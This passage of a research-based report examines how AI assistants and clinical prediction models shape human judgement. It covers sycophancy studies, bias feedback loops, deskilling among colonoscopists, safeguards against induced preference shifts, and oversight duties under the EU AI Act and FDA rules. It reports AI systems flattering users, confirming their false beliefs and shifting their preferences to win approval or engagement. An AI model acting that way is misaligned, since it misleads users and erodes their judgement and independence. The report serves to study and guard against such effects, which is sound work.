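The example assumes that people may approve of something that weakens their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

In the study, a person counts as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases included an assistant confirming a user's delusion, or making moral judgements or personal decisions for a user who routinely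 handed them over.

| | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements left to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions left to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. The potential for false beliefs came more often from Claude agreeing with users than from Claude inventing facts. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

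The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, which often meant they had expressed regret. Users may therefore rate harmful conversations highly unless they recognise the harm.

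Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but developers usually train on more than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is used to score answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses from Claude. The share of such responses barely changed, so selecting answers with this model neither increased disempowerment much nor prevented it.

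The study has several limits. A conversation with disempowerment potential may have contained good advice and done no harm. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed regret that a user expressed elsewhere. More than 95% of the automated ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Users chose whether to give feedback, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a different response. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, but a change in who gave feedback could explain that.

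### Experiments with agreeable assistants

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One of its experiments tested whether such agreement changes people's judgement by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

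Some of that difference may arise because the non-sycophantic AI criticised people. In a related experiment with written scenarios, the non-sycophantic response agreed with a public verdict that the person was in the wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

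Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice over that of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it was easy to talk to and understood them best.

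*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without an AI's help. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the AI than without it. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

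When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still did not leave them further apart than people without AI. Participants found this version less useful and enjoyable. The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information that comes with it.

These results may differ from those of the personal-advice studies partly because of the subject matter. An AI can supply facts about an investment, but in a quarrel it is given only one person's account. The preference results are also compatible, since people may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it. None of these experiments tested an assistant that learned from its users over time, so they show the effects of an agreeable manner but not whether adaptation would strengthen them.

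### Picking up a model's bias

People can also pick up a model's mistakes even when it doesn't flatter them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that response for 65% of new groups.

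Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. Over 300 rounds, their "more sad" responses rose from an unbiased 49.9% to 61.4% in the last block. They gave their own answer before seeing the classifier's in each round, so they could not have been copying it and must have learned its bias. When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow significantly.

Inconsistent training data explain why the classifier exaggerated a small bias. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If nothing in a picture helps to predict the label, the most accurate strategy is to always give the most common one. Similarly, if nurses' decisions were inconsistent and leaned slightly against one group of patients, AutoML software that selects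 models by accuracy could produce a model that consistently decides against that group.

In another experiment, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates, and a biased one distorted them by a similar amount, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. This is another reason not to rely on nurses' own accounts of a model's influence.

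The same effect appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

Glickman and Sharot don't know how long these effects last. They also used new people at each stage and did not retrain the classifier on the last group's answers. The experiments therefore show both links in the feedback loop, but not what happens over many rounds.

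### Losing practice

The evidence on lost skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (uncertainty range for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The study was not randomised, so seasonal changes or differences between patients may have contributed.

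The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what happened after doctors stopped using it. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| Colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
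|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may disappear once they stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost little because the AI had not improved their results and they may have paid it little attention. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss.

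Other replies have similar problems. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have improved naturally in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among trainees who had learned with AI, but it included only six doctors.

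### When deferring is reasonable

A person who follows good advice has not necessarily lost anything. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars without becoming less able to act on their values. They regard deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions against a person's values. They also accept that the high approval in their data could mean that users really want to defer.

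On this view, overruling users is paternalistic because it puts the operator's idea of what is good for people above their own. Someone who asks for a finished message to their sister and instead gets questions about their values may reasonably feel patronised. Sharma and colleagues' definition partly supports this complaint, since they warn that even a well-intentioned AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own. A ban on all influence would also rule out useful teaching and therapy.

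The objection is strongest when an operator refuses users' requests. It is much weaker against a decision not to train on users' approval, since they can still ask for whatever they like. Stated preferences can also conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant has to overrule one of these requests.

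Nurses' decisions affect other people, so the hospital has more right to interfere. It can require nurses to practise without flags, just as it requires them to wash their hands. This practice matters even when following the model is sensible, because somebody has to be able to take over if the model breaks down.

### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | At the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
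| Delayed or reflective ratings | Nurses rate flags weeks later, with the outcome in front of them | The software may already have changed their standards |
| Limits on personalisation | The software learns a nurse's preferred layout, but not which patients the nurse likes to see flagged | A model can influence people without knowing anything about them |
| Controls to inspect or reset a profile | Nurses can see and delete what the software has inferred about them | Deleting a profile does not undo changes in the nurse |
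| Regular unaided practice | Nurses judge some cases without flags | It takes time, and does not correct a changed belief unless nurses learn the answers |
| Penalties for shifting preferences | Training lowers the score of software that changes what nurses prefer | It can also discourage improvements |

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests, in simulation, a penalty for recommenders that shift users' preferences. The researchers trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They compared those changes with ones they considered safe, such as the drift expected under random recommendations. The penalty depends on how much less users would have valued the same items if their preferences had changed only in the safe way. By the researchers' measure,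 a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that looked only one step ahead, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

In the two-month example, the simplest safe standard is the nurse's original ratings. The one-click view scores 15 points at the time but 10 by that standard, a gap of 5. If training subtracts the gap times a weight, any weight above 0.2 brings the one-click view below the record view's 14. But the penalty would be the same if the nurse had good reasons for changing the ratings. A real operator would also have to infer preferences from clicks and guess how those preferences would have changed without the software.

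Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive instead of penalising the change. They moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the test with two random numbers but not in the simulated news service. The hospital could similarly rotate candidate models between wards. When the method works, people remain free to change their minds for good reasons, because the system isn't rewarded for changing them or for keeping them the same.

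The studies above offer indirect evidence for the other safeguards. Sharma and colleagues propose training on long-term outcomes and having assistants occasionally check in with users, but did not test either. Their approval figures suggest that delayed ratings would help when people come to regret what they did, but not when they still believe something false. Information about outcomes would help more than delay alone. In the example, the nurse later rates the one-click view 10, but might rate it lower after seeing a list of missed patients.

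Limits on personalisation would not have prevented the effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, because the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Such limits would still make it harder for a model to treat vulnerable users differently, as one did in the simulated-user experiment described earlier. Resetting the profile may also fail to change a user's habits, since a nurse who cleared it after months of using the one-click view would probably choose that view again. Showing the nurse the profile first might be more useful if it recorded, for instance, that the nurse rarely opens patients' records.

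Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to restore lost skill unless doctors also get feedback on what they missed. The Polish doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction, about 34 each, and detection fell in those procedures.

The practice on old cases suggested earlier could provide that feedback. If the nurses judged 50 such cases a month without flags, the hospital could also measure their skill. That would give 300 cases every six months, so a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% between one half-year and the next would be unlikely to be due to chance.

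## Dividing supervision among users, operators and regulators

Practice without the model can reveal that nurses' judgement is slipping, but only if somebody collects the results and has the power to act on them. The same applies to overrides, strange flags and rising readmissions. Nurses, the hospital and an outside body such as a regulator each see a different part of what a model does, so each can catch faults that the others miss.

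### What each party can see

Suppose 25 nurses share the hospital's 1,000 monthly discharges and follow the flags. Each nurse handles 40 patients, including 30 without a flag, about two of whom return. Then a fault doubles the number of returning patients the model misses, from 50 a month to 100. A typical nurse now has four unflagged patients return instead of two. That is weak evidence of a fault, because three or four of the 25 nurses would see at least four in an ordinary month. The hospital's total of unflagged returns normally varies by only about seven, so a jump of 50 is unmistakable.

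The nurse is better placed to notice a fault that affects few patients. If the screen shows no visits in the past year for a woman the nurse looked after in March, that one case is enough to reveal a broken data feed. The hospital's totals would hardly change if the feed failed for only one ward.

An outside body can pool results from several operators. Suppose ten similar hospitals buy the same model, and an update raises the number of missed patients at each from 50 to 57. Any one hospital would attribute that increase to chance. Across all ten, the total rises by 70, from 500 to 570, which is more than three times the typical chance variation of about 22.

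| | Sees best | Suitable tasks | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Single cases, including facts that are not in the records | Overriding, and reporting flags that make no sense | Gradual changes |
| Hospital | Patterns across nurses and months | Tracking reliance and drift, and pausing or reverting the model | Small faults that many hospitals share |
| Outside body | Differences between hospitals | Independent review, and warning other operators | Anything the hospitals don't record or report |

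Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) propose a similar division of work for clinical models in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*. Developers choose methods less sensitive to change. A team of clinicians and technical staff watches for planned changes, such as new diagnostic codes, and adapts the model in advance. Software monitors accuracy and the incoming data, and users report what still goes wrong.

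Hospitals have long relied on users' complaints by default. Davis and colleagues would make complaints the last resort, because a bad prediction may harm a patient before anybody notices it, and clinicians who have seen a model fail may stop trusting it. But they also describe faults that monitoring does not detect. For instance, an accurate model can become useless if the ward's routine changes and its flags start to arrive after patients have left. They did not test their proposed framework, which depends on users knowing that a model is in use.

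### Whether ordinary users find faults

Earlier sections gave mixed evidence on whether users catch a model's errors. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners caught some of the faulty scores, perhaps because they could look up the records behind the scores, but the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training missed many of the planted errors. A nurse who sees only a flag has less information to check it against than the screeners had.

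Users can also look for faults through user-led audits, in which they choose test cases and compare the results. The public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery were an informal audit of this kind. Users in OpenAI's A/B test, by contrast, had preferred the flattering model. People seem to find a fault like flattery more easily when they are looking for it than when they are judging one pleasant answer.

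Nurses could audit the readmission model with pairs of invented patients who differ in one respect, such as living alone. They would need a test copy of the model to keep the invented patients out of the hospital's records. This can uncover a fault that no nurse would recognise from 40 real patients a month. It can't show how often the fault occurs, so the analyst would then have to search the records for real patients it affected. Nurses will also test only for problems they have thought of.

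### When a human check excuses a flawed system

Many rules for automated decisions require a person to oversee the software. Ben Green argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm because people often cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring their oversight gives false reassurance. An agency can then adopt a flawed tool because a person oversees it, and the blame for a bad decision falls on the overseer instead of the people who chose the tool.

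Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, which would then need democratic review and approval, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Much of the later evidence supports the first step of the argument, since physicians often accepted wrong answers even when they had passages or explanations to check. The Allegheny screeners are a partial counterexample, because their record suggests that oversight can catch some faults when people have independent information. That is a reason to make a tool's owner prove that oversight works rather than to abandon oversight.

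Approval in advance can miss harm that develops later. The hospital's first model would have deserved approval, since it prevented 75 readmissions a month. The harm came a year later, when the hospital retrained the model on outcomes that the model's advice had changed. Institutional review therefore has to continue after adoption, and it will need reports and overrides from the people who use the model. A public vote on a discharge list would be excessive, though it may suit bail or child protection, where the choice of tool is more plainly political.

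Green's criticism applies more strongly to a law that requires only a human reviewer than to one that also sets standards for data, testing and monitoring.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 belongs to the broader type. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and certain systems in products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. An organisation that develops a system for its own use also counts as a provider, according to the full text of the Act as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital that builds its own model with AutoML would therefore have both sets of duties, including those that would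 otherwise fall on a manufacturer.

The rules on oversight, feedback loops and deployers do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The consultancy EY counts medical devices among these products in its *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A private hospital might therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old model unchanged, but continuing to retrain it could end the exemption.

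All providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they do not have to guarantee what any individual knows. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities began enforcing this duty in August 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, which the Article calls automation bias.

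Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a nurse can know about the bias and still accept a wrong flag at the end of a long shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and the expected difficulty of testing compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of the bias do not match the legal division of responsibility. For example, a supplier can redesign the hospital's screen, but only the hospital can give the nurse fewer patients.

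Using the measures described earlier, the hospital could have nurses judge old cases, some with wrong flags, and report how often they kept a correct answer. Article 14 does not set a minimum for this or any other measure of reliance. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after deployment. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. A coding assistant that updates itself every five hours clearly continues to learn, so the article would cover it if it were high-risk. It is less clear whether a hospital's system continues to learn if the hospital replaces one fixed model with another each year.

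The reference to biased outputs also fits the hospital poorly. Its first model correctly rated the flagged patients' risk at 60%, and the loop arose because the support programme worked. The bias appeared only in the second model. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify other legal difficulties with the Article. Article 10 partly fills the gap. It requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and it applies whether or not the system continues to learn.

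The 2026 amendment also allows providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data when necessary to detect and correct such biases. A hospital could use this provision to check whether nurses' overrides disadvantage an ethnic group, but the provision does not require it to do so.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

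Article 72 of the Act requires providers to run their own monitoring throughout a system's life. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to dealing with systems that keep learning. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers can therefore plan for retraining, and must list the planned changes in the instructions for use. A hospital that retrains a purchased model outside such a plan could unintentionally take on the provider's duties.

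Details may still change for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.

### US rules on medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the law firm Cooley sets out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026):

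- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on it.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA applies these conditions. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January that had replaced the 2022 guidance.

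The hospital's model might fail the fourth condition, because a nurse who sees only a flag cannot review the reasons for it. Timing could also be a problem, because the flag appears on the day of discharge. According to Cooley's account of the 6 January version, software counts as a device if its recommendations require an immediate response, such as within 24 hours. Showing the flag two days earlier, with the main facts behind it, would strengthen the case for an exemption and give the nurse time to check.

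Software that predicts a patient's response to a clinical intervention also counts as a device. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting how each patient would fare with and without treatment, which avoids some of the harm from ordinary risk scores. If the support programme counts as a clinical intervention, this safer design could bring the hospital's supplier under stricter rules and so discourage the supplier from adopting it.

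The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's position on risk scores and on software that offers a single recommendation. Cooley says that single-recommendation software can now qualify as exempt. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a narrower change. It says that the FDA still interprets the statute as before but will use its discretion not to enforce it where only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA does not define. The difference matters to suppliers because an agency can withdraw its discretion more easily than Congress can change a law.

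Green's criticism applies more strongly here than to the EU Act. The fourth condition exempts software from device regulation partly because a professional can check it, but the experiments with physicians show that people who can check often don't, or check badly. Cooley notes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single journal article from 2004, and calls the point controversial. The citation is old, but the experiments with physicians support the concern.

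For software that does count as a device, the FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for future updates in advance by submitting a change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA guidance, August 2025 version) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

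A plan with a poor validation method can let a harmful update through. Suppose the supplier of the readmission model plans to refit it every year and test it on the latest records. After a year of full enrolment, the second model rates the flagged patients' risk at 30%, and the records show that 30% of them returned. The model passes the test, and those patients lose their places in the programme that had lowered their risk. To prevent this, the plan would have to require validation on patients whose care the model had not influenced, or a correction for the programme's effect. The EU's provision for planned changes carries the same risk.

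### The rules at the hospital

If the hospital is in the EU, built its own model and falls under the high-risk rules, the Act would settle some questions and leave others to the hospital.

| Question | What the Act requires | What the hospital has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who records overrides? | The system logs events relevant to risk and monitoring | Whether the logs include nurses' decisions and reasons |
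| Which measure triggers a review? | Monitoring, and suspension if use may present a risk | The measure and the threshold |
| Who may stop retraining? | Overseers can stop the system, and the provider must correct, withdraw or disable one that breaks the rules | Who can freeze the model while it stays in use |

The ward's software should record overrides automatically, since busy nurses will forget to record some. Each entry needs the flag, the model version, the nurse's decision and the time, with a reason if the nurse gives one. Six months of logs would cover only 6,000 discharges. If data protection law allows it, the hospital should keep the logs for at least a year to judge whether overrides help, and for longer to compare one annual update with the next.

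Precision would be a poor trigger for a review, because it falls from 60% to 30% when the programme works. The hospital could start a review if, in a month, more than 70 unflagged patients return, compared with the usual 50, or the model flags fewer than 210 or more than 290 patients. Chance alone would set off one of these alarms less than once in ten years. The flag count gives the earlier warning. If the retrained model dropped all 250 flags, the hospital would notice within a day or two, but the extra readmissions would take weeks to show. A third trigger could be a fall in nurses' accuracy on their unaided practice cases.

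This failure would probably go unreported under the Act's duty to report serious incidents. Serious incidents include those that lead to death or serious harm to health, but each of the 75 extra readmissions a month would look like an ordinary patient becoming ill again. Several reports from nurses about the same kind of patient should also start a review, even if every total looks normal.

Pausing the flags does so little harm that a senior nurse can order it without waiting for the analyst. The model prevents 75 readmissions a month, so a mistaken pause leads to at most two or three extra readmissions a day, and probably fewer, because nurses can still give out places on their own judgement. The screen has to show when the flags are off.

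Freezing the model does even less harm in the short term. Scotland's admissions score held up for three years without retraining, so the hospital could let the analyst, the senior nurse or the head of the programme each stop an update alone. Restarting updates should require the agreement of more than one of them, and should not depend on the analyst who built the model. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o's update but could not prevent its release, and the hospital's nurses would be equally unable to stop an update if they could only give advice.

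A hospital that is both provider and deployer can report only to the authorities, who can demand its documents and logs but may never have a reason to ask. In the US, if the software is exempt, the FDA will not review it as a device. In either case, the hospital could arrange its own outside review, for example by exchanging override records and test results with another hospital that runs a similar model. The two would first have to agree on common definitions, because their results would not be comparable if one counted readmissions within 30 days and the other within 90.
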